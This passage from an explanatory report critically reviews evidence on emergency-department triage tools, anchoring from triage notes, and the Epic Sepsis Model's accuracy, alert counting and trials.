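The finding also doesn't imply that nurses should agree with the tool more often. A nurse who always agreed would do only as well as the tool. To do better, she has to disagree sometimes and be right when she does, so a hospital that pressed its best nurses to comply could make them less accurate. Checking how accurate the same nurses were before the tool arrived would help distinguish between some of these explanations. Randomly hiding the recommendation for some patients would do this better, and would also show how much the tool helps the average nurse.

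A study of a different model suggests that adding a nurse's judgement doesn't always help. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, Nover and colleagues (2025) had triage nurses predict whether patients would be admitted, over 46,912 visits. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, and combining the two was no better than using the model alone. But predicting admission is a narrower task than triage, and combining two predictions differs from letting a nurse decide when to overrule a model.

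### What the extra visits were worth

Levin and colleagues used the same three departments to estimate the tool's financial value to a hospital. Revenue rose from $138.3 million in the 180-day periods before the tool to $153.7 million in those after it, mostly because completed visits rose by 9.6%. The researchers estimated costs in two ways rather than measuring them. If most of an emergency department's costs are fixed, because it must be staffed however many patients arrive, $12.6 million of the extra revenue was added margin. Assuming instead that every visit costs the same reduces the added margin to $0.9 million.

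They then calculated the most a hospital could pay, without losing money, for a tool that made its department 5% more efficient. In a department with more demand than it can meet, the maximum is $66.02 per visit by the first method and $4.69 by the second. In one with no extra patients to treat, it is $8.00 by the first method, and by the second the hospital would lose money at any price.

All the larger figures depend on the claim that the tool made room for the extra patients. Levin and colleagues support it by noting that the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292 and that the departments added no staff or space. But US emergency departments have to accept whoever arrives, so a faster department gains visits mainly when fewer people give up and leave. In the study's own counts, 2.3% of patients left early before the tool and 2.2% after. Nearly all the growth came from more people arriving,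 as would be expected after a pandemic with or without new software.

Danaher funded this analysis. Levin and Hinson, who co-wrote it, work for a Danaher subsidiary, and they and Johns Hopkins are entitled to royalties from the technology. Hinson also co-wrote the 2025 study. Taylor, who led that study, has received research funding from another Danaher company.

### The Istanbul trial

A randomised trial would remove the problem of seasons, and a study in Istanbul appears at first sight to be one. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, divided 18,000 adults equally among the Emergency Severity Index, the Manchester Triage System and Infermedica, an AI system that asks about symptoms and suggests an urgency category. Patients in the Infermedica group waited 15 minutes on average for a physician, compared with 25 in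 the Emergency Severity Index group and 35 in the Manchester group. Their odds of dying in the department were 61% lower than those of the Manchester group.

These results are very hard to believe. The study excluded everyone who arrived unstable or in need of immediate life-saving treatment, so deaths should have been rare. Yet the confidence interval for the odds ratio in the comparison with Manchester is narrow (0.32 to 0.47). With 6,000 patients in each group, an interval that narrow implies something like 500 deaths, all of which would have happened inside one emergency department among patients who arrived over 23 days.

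The groups also differed from the start. Boğa classed patients as good, moderate or poor risks by their vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, supposedly in the same way for all three systems. In the Manchester group 20.0% were poor risks, compared with 9.9% in the Infermedica group. Chance doesn't explain a gap that large between randomised groups of 6,000. Either the Manchester patients were sicker, or the triage system influenced the classification.

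Other figures are odd in smaller ways. Two physicians looked for triage errors in 300 charts per group, but the paper tabulates the results as though they had read all 6,000. It gives Infermedica an error rate of 0.93%, which would be 2.8 charts out of 300. It reports satisfaction scores for all 18,000 patients, although only 12,800 answered the survey. The scores all fall between 8 and 10 in the Infermedica group and between 6 and 8 in the Manchester group.

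It isn't clear whether this study was a trial. Boğa calls it both randomised and observational. An ethics committee approved it seven months after the last patient's visit and waived consent because the research used routine data and involved no intervention beyond standard care. But the hospital's standard care was a three-colour triage system, which was not one of the three systems compared. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the study should not count as evidence that AI triage saves lives.

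Even a well-run trial of this design would have the weakness that moving one group forward pushes the others back when patients from all three groups share a waiting room and the same physicians. Randomising whole days or whole departments would show whether patients overall wait less.

### A routing rule at the Mayo Clinic

Hodgson, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), working with the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, used machine learning to write a rule that staff follow without software at the triage desk. The rule sets out which patients a physician should first see in a chair, without waiting for a bed. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Emergency Department Vertical Patient Flow Optimization*, they report training a model on 49,350 visits to predict who would need a bed, with an AUROC of 0.85. They then used its predictions in a mathematical model of the queues to compare the time lost by sending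 a patient who needs a bed to a chair with the time lost by the opposite mistake.

They then simplified the result into a decision tree. Patients at levels 4 and 5 go to the chairs, as do level 3 patients with skin, urinary or eye complaints. When the department is over capacity, other waiting patients can be seen there too. Feizi, Orfanoudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments*, found that the tree departed from the mathematically best policy in only 4.3% of cases. Staff can see exactly why the tree sends a patient to a particular place, which they can't see from TriageGO's written reasons. But the tree relies on the level the nurse assigns, so a patient wrongly put at level 4 goes to a chair, though a physician may see that patient sooner and notice the mistake.

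The department tried the rule in spring 2024, with about five weeks of the old practice, three weeks of training and five weeks of the new practice. The average stay fell from 259 minutes to 248. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, staffing and crowding, the estimated reduction was between 7.5 and 11.9 minutes.

Machine learning may have contributed little to the change, and a memo telling staff to see more patients in chairs might have worked nearly as well. The number of patients seen in chairs rose from 200 to 679, but 342 of the extra 479 were at triage levels 4 and 5, which an ordinary fast track already takes. The model's more distinctive suggestion was to send level 3 patients with skin, urinary and eye complaints to the chairs, but staff sent only 21, or 8.6% of those eligible.

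The timing also allows other explanations. The department had recently opened, and staff in a new building tend to get faster as they learn where things are. The researchers could not see visit dates for privacy reasons, so they could not check whether stays were already getting shorter before the rule came in. The study had no comparison department, and Feizi and colleagues suggest running the next one at two similar departments at once or using a design closer to a randomised trial.

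INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, calls the study a 13-week field trial and says that care was as good as before, because patients were no more likely to return within 72 hours. The return rate was 3.89% before and 3.84% after. But the rule newly affected only about one patient in eleven, or 479 patients. If 5% of them had come back because a physician missed something while they sat in a chair, the overall rate would have risen by about 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

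## A triage note that names a diagnosis

A triage nurse chooses a level and types a few words about why the patient has come. For Mrs Doyle, the nurse could type "shortness of breath" or "shortness of breath/heart failure". Both would be true, and the physician can see her heart failure in her record either way. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined whether the longer note makes physicians less likely to look for a clot in the lung. They analysed 108,019 visits by people with known heart failure who arrived short of breath at 104 US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in 4,392 of these visits (4.1%).

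The notes contained no score or recommendation, and no algorithm helped produce them, so any effect they had on what physicians did came from a few words.

### Two illnesses and their tests

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up in the lungs. Physicians check for a flare-up with a blood test for BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases, and treat it with drugs that make the patient urinate more. A lung clot blocks the blood supply to part of the lung and can kill within hours. Physicians look for a clot with a blood test called D-dimer, a chest CT with injected dye, a scan that compares airflow with blood flow, or an ultrasound of the legs, where most of these clots form. The usual treatment is a drug that stops clots from growing.

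A high BNP doesn't rule out a clot in the lungs. Many people with heart failure have a high level even when their condition is stable, and a large clot can raise it by straining the heart. A physician who suspects heart failure and orders only this test will often get a result that seems to confirm the suspicion.

Ly and colleagues excluded patients receiving only comfort care. They also excluded patients who had recently filled a prescription for a blood thinner, because those patients might already be under treatment for a clot, and patients with an outpatient appointment on the same day, because the clinician they saw might have supplied the diagnosis in the note.

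### Fewer tests for clots

The table gives the results after adjustment for differences between the two groups of patients.

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time from arrival to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | +15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
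| Tested for BNP | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot diagnosed in the department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

When the note mentioned heart failure, physicians tested for clots about a third less often and ordered the blood test for heart failure more often. This pattern is consistent with the note having shifted their suspicion from clots to heart failure. Physicians who were simply busier, or more sparing with tests, would have ordered fewer of both.

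The delay is weaker evidence. Dinerstein, in *The Hoofbeats of Zebras*, points out that the time to a test also depends on how busy the scanner is and whether the laboratory has reported the results needed before a scan with dye. Triage may also contribute, because time was measured from arrival and the analysis did not adjust for triage level. Patients with the longer note may have spent the extra minutes waiting to see a physician rather than waiting for one to suspect a clot.

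### Clots that turned up later

Testing one group less is a mistake only if its patients were about as likely to have clots as the other group's. Ly and colleagues argue that they were, because about 1% of each group had been diagnosed with a lung clot within 30 days of the visit. They assume that a clot keeps causing breathlessness until someone finds it, so clots present at the visit should have been found by then. If both groups had clots equally often, and physicians found fewer in the department when the note mentioned heart failure, they must have diagnosed more of that group's clots late.

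This result depends on few patients. After excluding people with an earlier clot diagnosis, Ly and colleagues had 4,219 visits in which the note mentioned heart failure. Physicians diagnosed 43 clots in this group within 30 days, 2 of them in the department. In the other 97,699 visits they diagnosed 1,081, of which 231 were in the department. Wilson, a Yale physician who reworked these numbers, calculates that if all the clots were present from the start, the departments missed 95% of them in the first group and 79% in the second. At the second group's rate, physicians would have found about nine of the 43 in the department instead of two. Chance alone would produce a shortfall of seven patients or more less than 1% of the time.

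The weak point is the assumption that the clots were already there at the visit. Some patients probably developed theirs later, for instance while lying in a hospital bed with heart failure. Suppose half of the late-diagnosed clots in the larger group formed after the visit, and three-fifths of those in the heart failure group did. Then the heart failure group would have had about 35% fewer clots at the visit, and physicians would have been right to test it a third less. These fractions are invented, but they show that a small difference between the groups would be enough to justify the gap in testing.

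The 30-day count could also err in the other direction. Some patients may have died of a clot that nobody diagnosed. If physicians continued to test the heart failure group less after the visit, more of that group's clots would be missing from the count.

Another of Wilson's figures fits anchoring poorly. About 0.5% of the tested patients in the heart failure group had a clot, compared with 1.7% in the other group. If the note made physicians overlook clots, they should have tested only the most suspicious cases and found clots in a larger share of them. The lower share suggests that these patients were at lower risk, or that the note made physicians worse at choosing whom to test. The difference could also be due to chance, since about six positive results instead of two would have matched the other group's rate.

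Even if the diagnoses were late, the study doesn't establish how late. A patient whom the ward team scanned the next morning counts the same as one who came back three weeks later. Ly and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether anyone was harmed, and that anchoring probably accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnosis.

### What the nurse may have known

The nurses tended to mention heart failure when it was a more likely diagnosis. Walsh-Blackmore, who reviewed the study for emergency physicians, notes that 44% of the patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had been in hospital for it within the past year, compared with 26% of the others. A fast pulse, which can be a sign of a clot, was less common among them (14% compared with 21%), as were low oxygen, recent cancer and a previous clot.

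Ly and colleagues adjusted for all of these differences, and for others such as age, lung disease, recent surgery and the duration of the patient's heart failure. They also compared visits to the same physician, so the result cannot be due only to physicians who order few tests working alongside nurses who name diagnoses. The adjustments reduced the gap in testing only slightly, from 5.2 percentage points to 4.6. Unrecorded differences would have to matter more than seven times as much as the recorded ones to explain the remaining gap.

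That is possible because the data lack some of the best clues. Physicians often estimate the risk of a lung clot with the Wells score, a checklist of seven items, but the researchers had only four. They lacked the two worth the most points, signs of a clot in the leg and the physician's view that a lung clot is the most likely explanation. A nurse who sees two swollen ankles, typical of heart failure, may write a different note from one who sees a single swollen calf. The physician will see the same legs and rightly order different tests for the two patients, regardless of the note.

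A patient who tells the nurse that her heart failure is playing up again will probably tell the physician too, so her account could influence both of them. Ly and colleagues concede that they can't exclude this, but reply that the wording did not predict fewer clots by 30 days, whatever its source. However, the confidence interval is compatible with a fifth fewer clots in the heart failure group, which would justify some of the reduction in testing. Their reply also still depends on the assumption about new clots.

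Chance differences between triage nurses could separate the effect of the wording from that of the patient's condition. Some nurses presumably name a diagnosis out of habit and others rarely do, so researchers could compare their patients, as Woodworth and Holmes did for strict and lenient nurses. *Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses the nearly random pairing of patients with emergency physicians to study how mental load affects diagnosis and treatment.

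An earlier study by Ly comes closer to such a design. According to UCLA Health, the health system of Ly's university, it covered 417,000 breathless patients at the same 104 hospitals. It found that physicians tested more for lung clots after seeing a patient who had one. One patient's clot doesn't affect the next patient's risk, so real differences between patients are a less likely explanation. Factors other than the patient in front of them evidently influence physicians' testing for clots, though this doesn't prove that triage notes do.

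### The same facts in different words

Experiments with written cases can hold the patient's condition constant. In *Framing of clinical information affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy* (2019), emergency and internal medicine doctors read one of two versions of a case, assigned at random. The facts were identical, but one version's wording pointed towards a lung clot. Every doctor who read that version considered a clot, compared with half of those who read the other.

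Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, repeated the test with 39 emergency physicians in the Philadelphia area. Their suggestive version put the clues to a clot at the beginning and used textbook terms such as "hemoptysis". The other version scattered the same clues through the text and said "blood-tinged sputum" instead. Physicians who read the suggestive version were again more likely to list a clot among their top three diagnoses and, if they listed it, more likely to put it first.

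These experiments show that wording alone can change which illnesses a physician considers. But their wording drew attention to a clot, while the triage notes may have drawn attention away from one by naming another condition. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to critics of the veterans study, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that controlled experiments with diagnostic labels would be useful.

Reviews of real cases also point to anchoring. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* identified it in 16 of 30 emergency cases, more than any other bias, and "triage cueing" in eight. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* cites a study of patients who went from the emergency department to an ordinary ward and needed intensive care within 48 hours. In that study, anchoring was the most prominent bias among the discordant diagnoses in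 2019. It is easy to read too much into these findings, because anyone who knows that a diagnosis was wrong can usually find an early impression to blame, and reviews of failures leave out the physicians who stuck to a first impression and were right.

Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, question whether anchoring is the right name for the effect of a diagnostic label. In classic anchoring experiments, even an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. A diagnosis also gives the physician a hypothesis, and confirmation bias may then lead her to look mainly for evidence that supports it. The extra BNP tests in the veterans study fit this account. The distinction affects the remedy. Considering several diagnoses at the outset may weaken an anchor, but confirmation bias may persist unless the physician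 looks for evidence against the diagnosis she favours.

In an interview for Healio's *How anchoring bias can impact ED diagnoses*, Ly suggests that doctors referring patients to specialists write "chest pain" instead of "stable angina". Writing the symptom instead of the diagnosis at triage would do Mrs Doyle little harm, because her heart failure is already in her record. In other cases the writer knows something the reader doesn't, and leaving out the diagnosis would lose that information. Walsh-Blackmore would keep the information and train physicians to respond to it better.

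### From a nurse's note to a software summary

Software can now write the first words a physician reads about a patient. The veterans result applies to this software only if the nurses' wording itself caused the change in testing, rather than whatever led them to choose that wording. Physicians would also have to read the software's summary before settling on a diagnosis and give it about as much weight as a nurse's note.

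The evidence on how much weight clinicians give AI output is mixed. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment mostly kept their own answers even when the AI was right. But at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, trainee doctors edited a smaller share of discharge summaries when AI had drafted them, although senior physicians found more inaccuracies in those drafts (Becker's Hospital Review, *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*). Clinicians may be less wary of summaries than of recommendations because summaries look like background information.

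The effect also depends on what goes into the summary. Software that had asked Mrs Doyle about her calf and her coach journey could put both in the first line, and the framing experiments suggest that her physician would then be more likely to think of a clot. More generally, summarised and visualised information improved physicians' case summaries and care plans in a randomised trial, while access to more notes did not (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026, *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*).

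If a misleading label has the same effect when software writes it, the total harm could be much greater. Nurses mentioned heart failure in 4% of these visits, and the difference amounted to about seven delayed diagnoses of clots across 104 hospitals in eight years. At the adjusted rate, software that also named heart failure in the other 96% would have delayed about 150 more diagnoses.

Asking physicians to rate the summaries would probably not reveal this. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, 21 emergency physicians rated one-line summaries for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. "Shortness of breath/heart failure" would score well on accuracy, since every patient in the veterans study had heart failure. A better experiment would randomly vary whether the summary names a diagnosis, then count the tests physicians order and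 the clots they miss.

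## The Epic Sepsis Model and its alerts

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Antibiotics and fluids work best when started early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But its signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, have many other causes, and clinicians often can't be sure that a patient has sepsis until the illness is well advanced.

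Epic Systems sells the electronic health record software that many US hospitals use, along with the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes from whatever the record then contains, such as vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses. A patient who spends six hours in the emergency department will get about 24 scores. The scores run from 0 to 100 and rank patients without giving a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

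Clinicians usually learn of a score only when it crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen. The form of the alert varies between hospitals. *Alert to Action* describes a hospital system where a banner appears in the record, followed by a checklist and a timer beside the patient's chart. That system didn't use its prediction algorithm in the emergency department, because the record holds too little information at triage. Nurses there asked patients with abnormal vital signs a few screening questions instead.

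### The first version at Michigan

Epic released the first version of the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression, which gives each piece of data a weight and combines them into a score. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of the model on 38,455 admissions to the university's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The table reconstructs their results at a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

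| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged a third of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its alerts carried little information. Without the model's score, a physician could put a patient's chance of sepsis at 6.6%. An alert would raise this to 12%, and the absence of one would lower it to 5.4%.

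The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases. Epic said that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold, and that each hospital should tune the model before using it.

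Different staff may well need different thresholds, but a higher threshold would have added to the 1,709 missed cases, and no threshold could have improved the AUROC.

Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and did not get timely antibiotics, so an alert might have helped them. To find them, staff would have had to assess 6,971 flagged patients, or 38 for each one. The other 660 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged received timely antibiotics.

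### When sepsis starts, and who decides

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the gap between the two sets of figures to how Epic defined sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), he says that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently. He also says that it dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on that onset time learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

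The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis was and when it began, but he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

The disagreement matters because the first version also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a physician suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00, the score jumps at 2:15, and laboratory results confirm organ damage at 4:00. In a study that dates sepsis to 4:00, the model would appear to have given nearly two hours' warning, although the score rose only because the physician already suspected sepsis.

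Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the AUROC of the model's first version fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that the model picked out high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but 63% of the time before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. It concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion rather than physiology.

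That may be too strong, because clinicians recognise the obvious cases first and the remaining cases are harder for any model. But those are also the cases in which a physician could learn something new from an alert, and the model performed about as well as chance on them.

The first version also performed better at some hospitals than others. Across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to detect in patients who are already very ill.

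### A second version, tuned to each hospital

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a research definition that combines signs of failing organs with a suspected infection. Hospitals can refit the model to data from their own past patients.

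*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested refitted versions of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Wong and a co-author, Singh, had both worked on the Michigan study that criticized the model. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the score threshold at each that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

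| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, per patient | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

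The second version did better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between 7% and 14%.

The same score meant very different things at different sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed well over 40% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

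The last row of the table concerns the period before a physician has seen much of the patient. In the first hour, the second version's scores are unreliable without a blood count, so Epic advises ignoring them. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At this threshold, the model caught 60% of the included sepsis cases at Michigan, or about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases if the excluded ones count as missed. If Mrs Doyle has been in the department for 40 minutes without a sepsis alert, the software may not yet have a usable score for her.

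Clinicians' decisions still affect which patients count as having sepsis. A patient meets Sepsis-3 in this study only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated isn't counted as a case, and missing that patient doesn't lower the model's measured performance. An alert can also be counted as correct because it prompted a physician to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who then meets the definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the second problem had little effect.

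The later version of the model did better than the first at predicting sepsis before clinicians suspected it. Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first sign of a clinician's suspicion, such as an order for a culture, antibiotics or a lactate blood test. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

### Three definitions at Mass General Brigham

Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. They checked 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition used in Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 for the one the CDC uses to track sepsis. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. The model is therefore likely to perform differently for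 a hospital that wants to improve its Medicare scores than for one that wants to find every Sepsis-3 case.

The overall AUROC of 0.89 also makes the model look better than it is. More than two-thirds of these patients went home from the emergency department, and almost none of them had sepsis. Ranking a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia raises the AUROC but has no clinical value. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. It was 0.95 for patients at level 4 of the Emergency Severity Index and lowest, at 0.74, for those at level 1, where sepsis was most common (18%).

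Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. For Sepsis-3, that holds when the cut-off is the first order for cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cut-off was the first lactate order. Precision rose, however, so part of the drop may be due to a change in which patients remained in the comparison.

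In a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responds that most of the studies tested first-generation models, and cites the validation at four health systems as evidence on the current version.

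Epic is right that the average is weak evidence about the second version, but many patients are still in hospitals that use the first. According to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### The same scores, counted two ways

The same scores can produce six or 24 false alerts for each true one, depending on how researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied two counting methods to scores from 31,951 visits in 2024 to three Boston-area hospitals. The hospitals were running the second version of the model without local tuning, and clinicians did not see its scores. Sepsis developed in 1,049 visits (3.3%). Any score of 25 or more counted as an alert.

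For the per-patient evaluation, the researchers took one score from each visit. They used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient didn't develop sepsis, the highest score of the whole visit. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. The model flagged 650 of the patients with sepsis and roughly 3,800 of those without it, or about six false alerts for each true one.

The *per-prediction* evaluation started two hours after admission and was repeated every hour. Each time, it compared the patient's highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. It calculated accuracy separately for each hour since admission, then averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The AUROC was 0.62. Only about 4% of the flags were correct, which means 24 false flags for each true one.

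Two hypothetical patients illustrate the difference between counting alerts per patient and per prediction. The first has a high score at ten hourly checks and goes home without sepsis. The second has a high score at six checks on her first day, recovers, and has a high score again at the last four checks before sepsis begins on her third day. Counting per patient gives one false alert and one true one, because her first day doesn't affect the count. Counting per prediction gives sixteen false alerts and four true ones.

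The per-patient method also relies on hindsight. If sepsis begins at six in the evening, the researchers know that a score at noon falls within the eight hours that count, but the nurse who sees the alert at noon doesn't. Short visits also improve the model's measured performance, because half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours and so had little time to set off a false alert.

The AUROC probably fell partly because of which patients were being compared. An hourly check on the second day includes only patients still in hospital, most of whom are ill. At Mass General Brigham, the model also ranked admitted patients less accurately than it ranked all patients who arrived.

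The figure of 0.62 may not apply elsewhere. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Both studies used locally fitted models, and neither averaged the results hour by hour as Tuttle and colleagues did, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the software.

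In all three studies, a small minority of alerts were correct when each prediction was counted separately. At the four health systems, staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

Which way of counting is better depends on how a hospital uses the score. If the hospital puts each flagged patient on a watchlist once, the per-patient figure is a fair guide to the workload. If the software interrupts a nurse each time the score is high, the per-prediction figure is closer to what the nurse experiences.

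### Muted alerts and tired staff

Clinicians who see mostly false alerts may start to dismiss them all, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* mentions that staff at a major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes this to workload as well as fatigue. The figure may also miss some alerts that staff acted on, because a nurse may respond to an alert without clicking to acknowledge it.

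Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false. When Tuttle and colleagues did the same, the per-prediction AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Their explanation is that patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alert earlier, which mutes later alerts closer to the event.

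Suppose an alert fires at noon and further alerts are muted until eight in the evening. Sepsis begins at nine. The noon alert counts as false because sepsis did not begin within eight hours. The software could have warned the staff again at two o'clock, seven hours before onset, but the mute delays any new warning until eight, one hour before onset.

In this example muting delays the useful warning but doesn't remove it, and a nurse who read the noon alert may still be watching the patient at five. An AUROC doesn't measure that, so 0.53 probably makes muting look worse than it is. A hospital could limit the harm by letting a sharp further rise in the score trigger a new alert during the mute, though none of these studies tested that.

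### Prompt responses to TREWS

The best-known evidence that sepsis alerts might save lives comes from a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins. TREWS prompts clinicians to open a page in the record and enter an evaluation of the patient. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases.

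Its rate of false alerts is lower partly because the version described there alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. Clinicians had asked for this requirement. It makes an alert more believable, but it also means the illness is further along when the alert arrives.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that, among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician responded to the alert within three hours. The review treats this difference as an effect of acting on the alerts. But Taj and colleagues point out that the patients were grouped by how clinicians behaved rather than at random. Physicians probably take longer to confirm sepsis when the case is confusing and the shift is busy, and such patients might die more often whatever the software did. The researchers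 adjusted for differences between the groups, but a patient's record doesn't capture everything that makes a case confusing.

The comparison also included only patients who had an alert, so at best it shows that answering alerts promptly is better than answering them late. It cannot show how the same patients would have fared in a hospital without TREWS.

Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with the Epic model. After a hospital introduced an alert based on the first version, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. However, the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases. If 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die, and staff then record sepsis in 50 more patients, who all survive, mortality falls from 20% to 13% although the number of deaths is unchanged.

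### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Randomisation avoids these problems, but few researchers have used it. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found 22 studies, only one of which was a randomised trial.

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (Scott, Sevick and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in four children's emergency departments in Colorado. The trial tested alerts from a model that predicted which children would go into septic shock, the stage of sepsis at which blood pressure fails. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every department starts without the alerts and the departments switch them on one after another, in random order. Until a department switched them on, the software generated alerts but hid them, so the researchers could compare similar children whose clinicians did and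 did not see one.

The alerts made no visible difference to whether children received timely treatment. Across 1,331 encounters, 39.0% did when clinicians could see the alerts and 38.9% did when they could not, according to Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.07, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.88 according to PACUPod, a podcast that discusses the trial. Applied to the 38.9% rate, that interval is compatible with anything from 28% to 54% of children receiving timely treatment, so the trial rules out a dramatic effect but could have missed a useful one.

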